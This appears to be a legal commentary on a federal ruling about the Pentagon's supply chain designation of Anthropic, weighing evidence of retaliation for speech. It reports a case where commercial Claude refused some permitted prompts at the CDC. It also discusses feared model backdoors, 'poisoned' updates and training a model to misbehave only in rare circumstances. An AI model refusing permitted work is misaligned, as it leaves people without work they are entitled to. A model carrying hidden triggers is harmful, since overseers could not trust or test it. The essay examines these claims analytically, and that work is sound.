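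Of the two facts Judge Lin cites about the private talks, the offer to help with a changeover is better evidence than the courteous emails. The emails prove little because a polite supplier can still refuse to compromise, and an angry customer may well call that strong-arming. The offer is more useful because a company that offers to leave is not exploiting its customer's dependence. Her argument still assumes that Trump and Hegseth chose a word that matched something Anthropic had really done. That assumption may be wrong, since their posts also accused the company of betrayal and of putting American lives at risk.

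Both readings can be true, since a company might use publicity to win better contract terms. But if a court must choose, Hegseth's post somewhat favors Judge Lin's reading, and Trump's favors the government's. That conflict is a problem on summary judgment, where Lin had to draw justifiable inferences in the government's favor. Deciding how a phrase is "best read" means choosing between plausible meanings, which is normally done at trial.

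The judge had some grounds for choosing between the readings of "strong-arm" anyway. Her free speech analysis mentioned no sworn statement from Trump or Hegseth about what they had meant, so the rival reading came from the government's lawyers and the posts themselves. Her finding on motive also doesn't depend on that word. Hegseth's attack on "sanctimonious rhetoric" is about speech whatever "strong-arm" means, and the Pentagon complained outright about the press in the Michael Memo.

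### A punishment announced before the findings

In August, Judge Lin added an argument based on how Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment. They posted it on social media before the Pentagon had begun the formal process of making the findings that section 3252 requires. She thought this order made little sense unless the aim was to "make a public example of Anthropic for daring to criticize the Administration".

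The order of events supports at least part of that conclusion. Trump posted at 3:47 p.m., more than an hour before the deadline Hegseth had given Anthropic, although Amodei had already refused publicly. Hegseth then directed his department to designate the company and added, "This decision is final." The memorandum assessing the risk is dated three days later, whereas an official who wanted to know whether a supplier was dangerous would ask for the assessment first.

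Hegseth's order that military contractors boycott Anthropic is even harder to explain as a security measure. At the hearing in March, the government's lawyer agreed that this part of Hegseth's post had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and did not reflect what the Pentagon immediately intended to do. When Judge Lin asked why Hegseth had published it, the lawyer answered, "I don't know." The government still refused to agree to an injunction against the boycott. Without legal force or a plan to carry it out, the order could work only by influencing the people who read it. Contractors read it, and many began looking for ways to stop using Claude.

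Trump and Hegseth may have had more innocent reasons for using social media. They announce many decisions that way, so the medium alone is weak evidence that they wanted to humiliate Anthropic in particular. Amodei had also made Hegseth's threat public the day before, and Hegseth may have wanted to answer in public. Judge Lin did not discuss either possibility, and neither explains why Hegseth called the decision final before anyone had made the findings.

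The larger gap in Judge Lin's argument is that the officials could have made an example of Anthropic without doing so *for criticizing the administration*. The form of the posts is good evidence that they wanted other companies to take notice, but it doesn't show what they wanted those companies to learn. The lesson could have been "do not criticize us" or "do not refuse our terms", and Hegseth's phrase about how not to do business suggests the second. Making an example of a company over contract terms might break other laws, and did in this case, but it would not be retaliation for speech. To show that the lesson was about criticism, Judge Lin had to rely on the wording of the posts and the other evidence.

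### What hostile statements can prove

Judge Lin relied on *Alpha Energy Savers Inc v. Hansen* (2004), a Ninth Circuit decision by Judge Stephen Reinhardt, to treat the posts as evidence of motive. The plaintiff, Robert Obrist, owned a company that insulated homes for low-income residents of Multnomah County, Oregon. He gave evidence for a former county employee who had accused two officials, Diane Hansen and Judy Swendsen, of race and age discrimination. Soon afterwards, the county began rewriting its contracts with insulation companies. Hansen told a staff meeting that she meant to "Rob proof" the new contracts, and told a colleague that she was "fixing it" so that Obrist would get no more work. His company got two of the 1,004 jobs the county awarded over about the next two years.

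Reinhardt held that a plaintiff must show that officials knew about the speech and provide at least one of three further kinds of evidence: that the punishment came soon after the speech, that officials expressed opposition to the speech "either to him or to others", or that their stated reasons were false. In a July 2026 employment case, the Ninth Circuit (2026) repeated that any one of the three may be enough.

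The county officials argued that Hansen's remarks showed only that she disliked Obrist and thought little of his work. The government similarly says that Trump's and Hegseth's posts show they were angry about something other than speech. Reinhardt answered the county officials that the hostile remarks had become more frequent and severe after Obrist helped the former employee. He added that speech does not have to be the only motive.

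Anthropic's evidence is stronger than Obrist's in one respect, because Hegseth condemned the company's "rhetoric" in the order that punished it. Hansen never mentioned Obrist's testimony in the remarks the court relied on. Trump's post is closer to Hansen's remarks, because he insulted the company without mentioning what it had said.

But *Alpha Energy* is a weaker precedent for deciding the question without a trial. The lower court had ruled for the county on summary judgment, so Reinhardt had to read the evidence in Obrist's favor, and he held only that a jury could find retaliation. He wrote that disputes about motive "normally should be left for trial". In *Lily Keyser v. Sacramento City Unified School District and James Sweeney*, a 2001 Ninth Circuit case that Reinhardt cited, the court likewise described evidence of expressed opposition as enough to create a genuine issue of fact. Judge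 Lin used such evidence to help show that there was no genuine issue, while reading the evidence against the government.

Katsas would give such language less weight in any case. He wrote that rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether executive action is lawful. His view has some merit, because politicians often write for their supporters, and a formal decision may rest on reasons that a post leaves out. But it applies better to the Section 4713 designation, for which Hegseth signed a separate written determination, than to the Presidential Directive. Trump's post was the entire decision, and agencies obeyed it at once. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform the same day. In *AFGE v. Trump* (2026), the Ninth Circuit discounted stray remarks in talking points, but the hostile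 words in both posts were part of the orders themselves.

Hegseth's post is good evidence that he had Anthropic's speech in mind and resented it when he ordered the punishment. Trump's is good evidence of political hostility and weaker evidence of hostility to speech. Neither post is enough to show that the hostility caused the punishment, because people often dislike someone for one reason and act against them for another. Hegseth could have made every complaint about contract terms and veto power against a company that had refused without speaking publicly. The two posts don't establish whether he would also have told military contractors to boycott that company, so other evidence is needed.

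## What the Pentagon's file said, and the sworn evidence against it

Besides the two posts, Judge Lin considered the Pentagon's written reasons for the Supply Chain Designation, nearly all of which are in the Michael Memo, a four-page risk assessment by Under Secretary Emil Michael. She read the memo's complaints about the press as direct evidence that Anthropic's speech had motivated the Pentagon, and she took the weakness of its other reasons as a sign that the department did not really fear sabotage.

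### How the risk "escalated"

Michael wrote that during the talks Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable technical and business negotiation" to an "unacceptable national security threat" for four reasons. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms that limited the Pentagon more than the law does, and had claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He also said that in the final weeks it had used the talks for its own publicity and behaved in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Finally, he said its leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations, although in his view the existing contract clearly permitted that use.

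The complaint about the press concerns speech, most of which Judge Lin found protected. The complaint about contract terms concerns the refusal, which she did not hold to be protected. The approval role belongs with the contract terms because, by Michael's account, Anthropic asked for it in a negotiating meeting. The question about military operations is harder to classify. An Anthropic executive asked it privately in conversation with a Pentagon contractor, and the public record does not include the exact wording. Judge Lin did not decide whether the First Amendment protected it.

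Elsewhere in the memo, Michael also gave Anthropic's decision to "publicly spat with DoW" as a reason to distrust the company, and he cited public statements by Amodei and others associated with it.

In the August ruling, the judge of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California concluded that Michael had found a supply chain risk "principally" because of Anthropic's conduct in the press. Parts of Michael's memo contradict her word "principally". He wrote that the risk had already increased because of the contract terms and the approval role. He also wrote that Anthropic was seeking "an operational veto" through its restrictive terms and that this "triggers the legal definition of supply chain risk". If he meant that literally, the contract terms were enough by themselves to meet the definition. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who gave a similar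 reason in early March, saying the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses.

Other parts of the memo support her. The usage restrictions were about two years old, and Michael later dated the request for an approval role to 4 December 2025, so neither was new when the Pentagon acted. The publicity was much more recent. The statute also requires an "adversary", so Michael had to show hostility as well as stubbornness. In his account of the escalation, he first used the word "hostile" about the press, then wrote that the question about military operations had compounded "this hostile posture". But *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic's main filing in the D.C. Circuit, quotes him as also alleging "hostility in negotiations".

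Judge Lin's reading therefore fairly explains why Michael considered Anthropic hostile, but it understates his objections to the contract. Anthropic did not need the stronger reading to prove its part of the claim, because speech only has to be a substantial motivating factor. Michael came close to admitting it was one when he listed press criticism among his reasons. The order and weight of those reasons matter more to the same-decision defense.

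### A file assembled in two business days

The two posts appeared on a Friday, and the government's index dates the Michael Memo to the following Monday. On Tuesday, the under secretary for acquisition and the chief information officer attached the memo to a joint recommendation, and Hegseth formally designated Anthropic. Anthropic did not see these papers until after it sued.

The government argued that Hegseth was entitled to prefer an outcome before his staff studied the question. It relied on *Biden v. Texas* (2022), in which the Supreme Court allowed officials to end an immigration program they already wanted to end. Judge Lin pointed out that the agency in that case had spent six weeks reconsidering a question it had examined before. Michael wrote his assessment one business day after Hegseth publicly called the decision final.

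Michael was also the wrong official to write it, since the regulations assign that task to the under secretary for intelligence. He said in a sworn declaration that his office had taken over AI supply chain assessments after reorganizations in 2025. Judge Lin did not accept this explanation, because Michael had not said that the intelligence official was unavailable or that the Pentagon had changed its regulations.

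Michael's role also affects how much weight his analysis deserves, because he was assessing the company he was negotiating with. The Information, a technology news site, reported that he had called Amodei a "liar" on X and said he had a "God-complex". Michael knew Anthropic's positions better than most people in the department, but the joint recommendation rested on his analysis, and the file contained no independent assessment to check it against.

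The file also contained no earlier warning. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had worked with federal agencies for several years with no documented supply chain concerns. In June 2025, the Pentagon and the General Services Administration approved Claude at the highest cloud security levels for unclassified and controlled information. When Hegseth threatened the designation in February, he did not say that Anthropic's models were unsafe or open to compromise, according to the undisputed account of that meeting. The government pointed to an earlier email in which Michael mentioned "the threat environment" and the need for trust, but he was asking Anthropic to trust the Pentagon.

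Only one document offered in support of the designation predates the posts, a vendor's "Due Diligence Preliminary Report" dated 26 February, two days after Hegseth made his threat. The report suggests that somebody had started gathering information before the decision, but Judge Lin found no evidence in it of the risks that Michael described. The file also lacked any discussion of milder measures, which section 3252 requires the secretary to consider. The government put the whole certified file on the public docket, so secret pages cannot explain these gaps.

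### The leaked message to Anthropic's staff

The government later tried to strengthen its case with a message that Amodei sent to Anthropic's employees on 27 February. He wrote it hours after the two posts, as OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced a deal with the Pentagon. Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon were saying as "just straight up lies". He told his staff that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept to its red lines.

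Michael cited this message in a declaration on 17 March. At the July hearing, Harlow, the government's lawyer, presented it as a sign of hostility toward the Pentagon's leaders, according to Parloff. The message cannot have been a reason for the designation, though. The Information published it on 4 March, the day after Hegseth made his formal determination, and nothing in the file suggests that anyone in the government had seen it earlier.

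The message is also weak evidence that Anthropic was dangerous all along, since Amodei wrote it in response to the blacklisting. The American Bazaar reported that he apologized the day after it appeared and said it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". In it he angrily criticized the government and a competitor, but he did not threaten to tamper with Claude. By relying on the message, the government made its case depend more on what Anthropic had said.

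### What Anthropic can do to a model in use

Michael's main technical fear was that Anthropic would interfere with Claude during a military operation "if it feels that its 'redlines' are crossed". He warned that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", and that the box might contain backdoors, which are hidden ways to access or control a system.

Anthropic answered with declarations from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, and its head of public sector business, Thiyagu Ramasamy. The government did not dispute their account of how the technology works.

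| Michael's claim | Anthropic's sworn answer | The government's position at summary judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation | It has "no back door or remote kill switch" and its staff cannot log in to change a running model | Offered no evidence that Anthropic could do this |
| Claude could "drift", getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data | A deployed model is static and does not change or degrade on its own | Offered no evidence against this |
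| A new version could contain hidden vulnerabilities | The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test every new model before approving it | Still relied on this risk, but offered no evidence that the tests would miss it |

To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model to replace the old one, whereas ordinary software companies can send small changes to a program that is already running. The Pentagon decides whether to install the new model. Before approving a model, testers give it prompts that imitate the work it will do, then compare its behavior with earlier results and with human answers. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests. Once the model is in use, the company cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so it would not know when someone had crossed one of its red lines.

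This evidence undercuts most of the claim about remote interference but is less conclusive about new models. Testers cannot try every prompt, and a developer could in principle train a model to misbehave only in rare circumstances. Harlow made a version of this argument in July. He said the Pentagon can take a rifle apart to check how it was made but cannot inspect a frontier AI model in the same way, and that every update is another chance to slip in an undisclosed guardrail. Judge Lin asked whether a drone maker could also hide something in its next shipment. Harlow answered that AI models are far larger and more opaque than other software. At the May hearing of the D.C. Circuit, which later ruled for the government, Judge Neomi Rao had likewise called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk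 Label*.

The government could have supported Harlow's argument with testimony from an expert on AI testing, but it offered no evidence that its existing tests would miss a flaw planted by Anthropic. Michael had mentioned an audit of Anthropic's software for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government did not claim that the audit had found any.

Opacity is also a poor reason for singling out one company, because every large language model is opaque. Judge Lin wrote that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It conceded this partly by not arguing, in its defense of the designation, that any capability unique to Anthropic had driven its assessment. The government therefore had to rely on its distrust of Anthropic to explain why the company was a threat and its competitors were not.

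### From remote shutdown to a "poisoned" update

In his 17 March declaration, Michael swore it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude "before or during a military operation". A week later, he filed another declaration, in which the section on Anthropic's access to its model discussed only the risks of updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were describing the threat as "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would deliberately supply a corrupted new version. They wrote that real-time access to deployed models was "not DoW's true concern".

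Mongan, Anthropic's lawyer, told Judge Lin that the government had changed its explanation only after the company showed that it had no control over deployed models. She agreed that the justifications had shifted and treated the shift as evidence of pretext, meaning the stated reasons were not the real ones.

But the government had raised the danger of a bad update before the lawsuit. Michael wrote in his memo about an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" and about Anthropic secretly changing the model "in advance". On 7 March, two days before Anthropic sued, Fortune (2026) reported that he had warned on a podcast that a rogue developer could "poison the model". The government dropped one of its original concerns and kept another, which is less suspicious than producing a new reason, though Judge Lin found that the dropped concern had been the main one.

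The government also took longer to abandon that concern in Washington than in San Francisco. In its April brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic responded to a newer declaration in which Michael listed ways the company could affect Claude even "[a]fter delivery to DoW", including access by "cleared Anthropic engineers". Anthropic answered that only the Pentagon could give those engineers access, and that they would work for the department and under its oversight. Judge Lin's file contained only Michael's two March declarations. She was right that nobody in her case disputed Anthropic's lack of control, but a month after those declarations Michael was still disputing it in the D.C. Circuit case.

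### The incidents behind the loss of trust

According to Parloff, Harlow accepted that the Pentagon needed specific facts to justify its distrust. Apart from Anthropic's contract position and its criticism of the government, he offered two incidents. Michael had described a third in his declaration of 24 March.

One episode took place in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, where the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partner companies to make a suitable version available. Harlow argued that the episode showed how a guardrail could block a permitted task, which might endanger soldiers and civilians in a war.

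That is a reasonable concern about reliability and a good reason to test a model on military tasks before depending on it, but it is poor evidence of sabotage. A user can see when Claude refuses a request, and the CDC had been using a product built for the general public. Judge Lin found nothing to suggest that the CDC suspected malice or negligence, or was unhappy with Anthropic's solution.

The question about military operations is more relevant because it involved the Pentagon's own use of Claude. Michael declared that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the propriety of that use to a company that supplied the Pentagon with operational software. Judge Lin noted that the executive might have doubted whether Claude could do the job, or had a moral or legal objection. Harlow insisted that the question was about propriety, but said he could not give details in public because the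 operations were active. He said the contractor had been alarmed too. He thought the question revealed a "corporate moral judgment" that Anthropic might build into a future model.

Even by Harlow's account, the executive only asked a question. Michael identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the operation, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the February posts that the company had no objection to Claude's use in it. The Pentagon could still reasonably dislike a supplier that asks such questions during a war. But to treat the question as a sign of sabotage, it had to assume that Anthropic would secretly corrupt a model to enforce an objection that its chief executive had denied.

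Michael based his claim that Anthropic wanted an approval role on a third incident. He swore that at the 4 December meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for permission to make an exception to a red line. In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic denied ever seeking a role in operational decisions and said it had offered contract language disclaiming any veto.

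At summary judgment, Judge Lin had to assume that a witness for the government was telling the truth, so it is fair to suppose that Anthropic's leaders did say this. She accurately described it as an offer to make the restrictions more flexible, since without an exception the use would have been forbidden. But a commander facing an attack would not want to wait for a software company to answer the phone, so Michael had good reason to find the offer unacceptable. This is his best argument for choosing another supplier. It is a much weaker argument that Anthropic was an adversary, because a company planning to interfere in secret would not need to ask for a phone call.

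Critics of the ruling have focused on this operational problem. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that the judge gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital AI vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses". Anthropic's only control was a contractual promise that it had no technical means to enforce, but a military planner might still worry about breaking that promise in an emergency.

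Thayer's argument also exposes a weakness in Judge Lin's description of the government's case. She wrote that Anthropic was unique only in having asked questions and publicly discussed the reasons for its refusal. But the refusal itself was also unusual, since Hegseth had told the company in February that the Pentagon's other vendors had never raised such concerns. Even without the technical differences, Anthropic differed from its competitors in its contract position as well as its speech.

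### What a weak explanation can prove

When officials give reasons that are false or keep changing, a court may infer that they are hiding the real one, because officials with an honest reason can usually state it and keep to it. This is why the Ninth Circuit in *Alpha Energy* counted false explanations among the kinds of evidence that can show retaliation.

Judge Lin made most of this argument in discussing the administrative law claims, where she relied on *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), about the first Trump administration's attempt to add a citizenship question to the census. The commerce secretary said he wanted the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Supreme Court found that this explanation did not match the evidence of how he had reached his decision, and sent the matter back to the agency. Judge Lin saw the same mismatch in the rushed file, the missing procedures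 and the changing rationale. She said Michael's optimistic email about a contract, sent the day after the designation, reinforced her conclusion.

On constitutional claims, courts may look beyond the administrative record. That rule makes sense for retaliation, because officials who punish a critic are unlikely to document that motive in a file they compile themselves. On the administrative law claims, Judge Lin could admit outside evidence only for limited purposes, such as explaining technical background or showing bad faith. She admitted Ramasamy's declaration for both purposes.

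The government objected that Anthropic should have sent that declaration to the Pentagon instead. Judge Lin answered that the company had not known the basis for the designation until after it sued. The government had also weakened its objection by using late evidence itself. It cited Ramasamy's description of the testing in its own brief, and it added Michael's two declarations to the administrative record even though he wrote them for the lawsuit.

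Ramasamy and Kaplan showed that Michael was wrong about the technology, but they could not show that he knew he was wrong. Judge Lin's account leaves open whether he did. In her due process analysis, she wrote that the assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", which the company could easily have corrected. A sincere misunderstanding would not be a pretext. But the Pentagon tested and operated Claude itself, so Michael could have checked his fears with people in his own department. The speed of the process suggests that he did not try very hard to do so.

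Proving that a stated reason was a pretext also does not establish the real motive. In the census case, the Supreme Court did not have to decide why the secretary wanted the question, because his contrived explanation was enough to make the decision unlawful. But to prove retaliation, Anthropic had to connect the punishment to its speech. Officials who exaggerated the danger might have wanted to punish the company's criticism, but they might also have wanted to punish its refusal or force it to sign.

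The government's statements support the last of these possibilities. According to Anthropic's brief, the government told Judge Lin in March that it would have taken none of these actions if Anthropic had accepted its contract term. That is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, because accepting the term would not make a potential saboteur trustworthy. But the statement suggests anger or pressure over the contract at least as much as hostility toward speech.

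Michael's complaints about the press show a connection to speech, which the technical errors do not. The complaints are strong evidence about the Supply Chain Designation, because Hegseth based it on Michael's analysis. They are weaker evidence about the Presidential Directive and the boycott, because Michael wrote them down three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced both.

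## Timing and conduct: would the government have acted anyway?

Hegseth's attack on Anthropic's "rhetoric" and Michael's complaints about the press are good evidence that speech was one reason for the punishment. The government could still win with the same-decision defense, but only by showing that it would have imposed the same punishment on a company that refused the same contract term but never criticized the Pentagon.

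Judge Lin took this rule from *Hartman v. Moore* (2006), in which the Supreme Court said officials must prove that they would have acted "even without the impetus to retaliate". The idea comes from *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977). Fred Doyle, a teacher, lost his job after he told a radio station about a dress code for teachers and, on another occasion, made obscene gestures at students. The First Amendment protected the call but not the gestures. The justices reasoned that Doyle should not end up better off than a teacher who had only made the gestures.

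By the same logic, Anthropic's public statements could not give it more protection than a quiet company had. But under *CarePartners*, the government had to show that it would have taken the same action against a quiet company, not just that it could have. Hegseth also had no legal power to order the boycott.

### The order of events

Most of the dates below come from the undisputed facts in the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The entry for 16 February comes from Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026).

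| Date | In private | In public |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | Amodei and Michael begin exchanging emails about the usage restrictions; the two sides meet | |
| 9 January 2026 | | Hegseth requires "any lawful use" clauses in AI contracts |
| 15 January | Amodei emails Michael a detailed explanation of Anthropic's guardrails | |
| January | | Amodei publishes his essay on the risks of powerful AI |
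| January and February | Both men mention the press "noise" in their emails | News reports describe the dispute and quote Hegseth |
| 12 February | | Amodei gives the New York Times interview |
| 16 February | | A Pentagon official says Hegseth is "close" to the designation |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Amodei and gives him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses" | News outlets report the ultimatum |
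| 26 February | A vendor completes a preliminary report on Anthropic | Amodei publishes his statement refusing the term |
| 27 February | | Trump posts at 3:47 p.m., and Hegseth a little over an hour later |
| 2 March | Michael writes his risk assessment | |
| 3 March | Hegseth signs the designation | |
| 4 March | Michael emails Amodei that they are "very close here"; Anthropic receives the designation letter | |

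The two posts came a day after Amodei's statement, and courts often treat such a short gap as evidence of retaliation. But they also came on 27 February, the deadline for accepting the contract term. Amodei had refused the term and criticized the Pentagon in the same statement, so the government could have been reacting to either.

### What the government argued, and the judge's replies

The government wrote in its brief that if Anthropic had refused "without making any public statements, DoW still would have assessed the same risk". It pointed out that Anthropic and Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years and that officials acted only after the company refused the term. According to Parloff, Harlow said at the July hearing that the Pentagon had known about Anthropic's earlier statements and still kept working with it, which "favors us".

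That argument is reasonable for Anthropic's general advocacy but weaker for its speech in early 2026, when the company was publicly disagreeing with the Pentagon's plans. An official who does not care what a supplier writes about AI in general may still resent being criticized in the newspapers.

The government's sentence also covers only the risk assessment. Even if Michael would have found the same risk in a company that had stayed quiet, the government still had to show that Trump would have banned that company from every agency and that Hegseth would have announced a boycott of it.

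Judge Lin replied that the two restrictions had been in force for two years, during which Anthropic received its Top Secret clearance and consistent praise. Mongan, Anthropic's lawyer, had told her it was "hard to swallow" that the restrictions suddenly became a supply chain risk on 27 February. The two-year history is good evidence that the restrictions themselves did not worry the Pentagon. It is weaker evidence about Anthropic's refusal to drop them, because the Pentagon did not ask it to until fall 2025, and working under agreed terms is different from rejecting a customer's new demand.

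The judge also found no mention of distrust in the record until the dispute had become public, "at which point" Hegseth raised the designation at the meeting on 24 February. Axios had reported the threat eight days earlier. Her sequence still holds, since press coverage had begun in January, but the words of the official Axios quoted suggest that Anthropic's refusal prompted the threat. He said that it would be painful to "disentangle" the Pentagon from Anthropic and that the company would "pay a price for forcing our hand like this". Criticism in the press would not have forced the Pentagon to replace Claude, but a deadlock over the contract might have.

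The Pentagon may also have distrusted Anthropic for a reason unrelated to publicity. The day before the meeting, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's CEO to Meet Hegseth Amid Feud Over Pentagon Work* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had become concerned after hearing that Anthropic had questions about Claude's role in the January raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. This was apparently the private question to a contractor that Michael later described in his memo. Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026) reported that Hegseth brought it up at the meeting and that Amodei denied Anthropic had raised any such concern.

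Pentagon officials also talked to reporters. They gave Axios some of its most hostile quotes, and Amodei complained to Michael in an email about public statements by "senior administration officials". This makes Michael's later complaint about Anthropic's use of the press look one-sided. But it also means that Anthropic's statements did not necessarily cause the distrust that appeared after the dispute became public.

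### Private bargaining and public punishment

The government's other argument was that "if this were really about speech", the Pentagon would have stopped negotiating after Anthropic went public. Judge Lin thought the continued talks supported Anthropic. She saw two separate courses of action. Michael and Amodei traded contract drafts by email until 4 March, while Hegseth threatened and then announced a public punishment amid heavy press coverage. She inferred that officials could accept Anthropic's private contract position and had punished its public criticism. She acknowledged that they might have "quietly made a deal" afterwards, but thought this only confirmed the retaliation.

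Her explanation accounts well for Michael's otherwise strange behavior. He wrote on Monday that Anthropic was an unacceptable threat and on Wednesday that a deal was close. If the posts were meant to humiliate a critic and had done so, the Pentagon could go back to buying Anthropic's product.

The two courses of action were less separate than she suggested. Axios reported that Michael attended the 24 February meeting where Hegseth made the threat. Michael later wrote the memo that justified carrying it out. More importantly, Hegseth himself connected the bargaining to the punishment when he said that Anthropic could avoid the designation by accepting the Pentagon's term. Officials who threaten a supplier while continuing to negotiate may simply be using the threat to get a better contract.

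### The claimed concession

Judge Lin's most ambitious reply relied on a court filing from the summer, in which the government wrote that the Pentagon feared Anthropic could secretly alter a model in advance "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". She took this as a concession that Anthropic "could not have avoided" the punishment by accepting the terms on 27 February. If so, Anthropic's refusal of the terms cannot have been the whole reason for the punishment.

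The government did not clearly concede that in this sentence. It was describing a danger it saw in Anthropic after the relationship had broken down, and it did not discuss what would have happened if Amodei had signed. Hegseth had offered to drop the threat if Amodei signed. According to Anthropic, the government told the judge in March that it would have taken none of the challenged actions if the company had accepted the term.

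Even a clear concession that the Pentagon would have punished a company that criticized it and then accepted its terms would not by itself defeat the same-decision defense. That defense depends on whether the Pentagon would have punished a company that refused the terms and kept quiet. The Pentagon might have punished both companies, in which case the concession would be true and the defense would still succeed.

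The filing exposes a conflict in the government's position. Mongan argued at the hearing that a real saboteur would promise anything and then commit the sabotage, rather than take a principled stand on usage restrictions. A signature from such a company would be worthless. If Hegseth feared sabotage, his ultimatum made little sense, and something other than Anthropic's refusal must explain his distrust. If a signature would have satisfied him, he did not fear sabotage, and the official reason for the designation was false.

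The second possibility hurts the government under section 3252, since Congress did not create the supply chain label as a bargaining tool. But it is the better of the two for the government under the First Amendment, because punishing a company purely to win a contract dispute is not retaliation for speech. The government's lawyers could hardly make this argument without giving up the designation, so they argued instead that the government feared sabotage.

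### Conduct that did not fit a fear of sabotage

The government usually proves this defense by showing that it had a sincere reason unrelated to speech. It did so in *AFGE v. Trump*, where the Ninth Circuit accepted that the president would have issued an order restricting federal unions even without hostility toward them, because the order had a legitimate national security basis. Judge Lin saw no such basis here. She pointed to three government actions, before and after the designation, that she considered inconsistent with a real fear of Anthropic.

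Judge Lin began with Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president compel companies to accept and prioritize contracts needed for national defense. A senior official told Axios that the idea was to force Anthropic to adapt its model to the Pentagon's needs, without any safeguards. Judge Lin reasoned that using the act this way would treat the company as essential to national security, not as a threat to it.

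Those two descriptions can both be true. A customer that depends on one supplier has good reason to worry about that supplier's reliability, and Claude was then the only AI model in use for the military's most sensitive work. But the Pentagon's proposed remedy, forcing Anthropic to make more software, does not fit a fear that the company might secretly corrupt it. Another official gave a simpler explanation before the meeting, saying "we need them and we need them now".

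Michael's email of 4 March is even harder to reconcile with the designation. He thanked Amodei for a fast reply, said that Pentagon lawyers had reviewed the draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." He added that he was running out of time. Amodei (2026) confirmed in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic received the designation letter the same day. Michael could not sensibly have believed both that Anthropic was a hostile company likely to endanger soldiers and that agreed contract language would make it an acceptable supplier. The email does not show which he believed, but the second belief fits the earlier correspondence.

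Anthropic also pointed out to the D.C. Circuit in March that the government had barred other contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying the Pentagon for up to six months. The government had a practical excuse, because it could not replace Claude overnight. But officials who expected sabotage during a military operation would presumably have removed Claude from the most dangerous uses first, and Judge Lin described no such step.

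The last piece of evidence concerned Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to use Mythos for defensive cybersecurity, and gave government partners access. Ten days later, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed "opportunities for collaboration". According to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

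At the July hearing, Judge Lin asked whether agencies doing national security work had expanded their use of Claude. Harlow objected that the information was sensitive and anything after the designation was irrelevant. She replied that she used to be a prosecutor and that what people do after a crime can shed light on their motives, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an account of the hearing on the forum LessWrong. Harlow said he was not authorized to answer, but offered to look into a written response and asked for a week.

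The judge was right that later conduct can be relevant, but Mythos is the weakest of her three examples. By April, her injunction had suspended the challenged actions, different officials were making the decisions, and the government had a new reason to want Anthropic's help. Officials may cooperate with a company they distrust if its product is valuable enough. But the injunction did not require anyone to adopt a new model, and the government offered no evidence to explain why it would discuss sensitive work with a suspected saboteur. However, the Pentagon had not fully reconciled with Anthropic. Harlow said it was still removing the company's products and expected to finish by 30 September.

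The threat and the email are strong evidence against the claim that officials feared sabotage, but much weaker evidence that officials were angry about speech. The government wanted Claude without restrictions, threatened to take it by force and kept negotiating after the designation, so it behaved much like a customer trying to win a contract dispute.

### The ultimatum of 24 February

The strongest evidence for the same-decision defense comes from Anthropic's own witness, Sarah Heck. In her undisputed account of the meeting, Hegseth said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by the deadline, he would designate it immediately and stop it from partnering with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. Those threats covered nearly everything that happened three days later, including the boycott and the government-wide ban.

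Hegseth said this two days before Amodei published the statement that Judge Lin emphasized. The statement therefore cannot explain why Hegseth made the threat, but at most why he carried it out or how angrily he did so. He also gave Anthropic only one way to avoid the threatened action, which was to accept the term. Nothing in Judge Lin's summary of the meeting suggests that he asked the company to stop talking to the press or offered to spare it if it refused quietly.

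Press reports from the time mostly agree with this account. Michigan Public (2026) reported that both sides described a vow to punish Anthropic for not accepting the administration's demands, although they disagreed about the exact threat. One person close to the talks mentioned only the possible loss of Anthropic's $200 million contract. If that had been the whole threat, the much harsher punishment on 27 February would suggest that Amodei's statement made a difference. But the government did not dispute Heck's fuller version, and Axios had reported on 16 February that a designation would force military contractors to cut ties with Anthropic.

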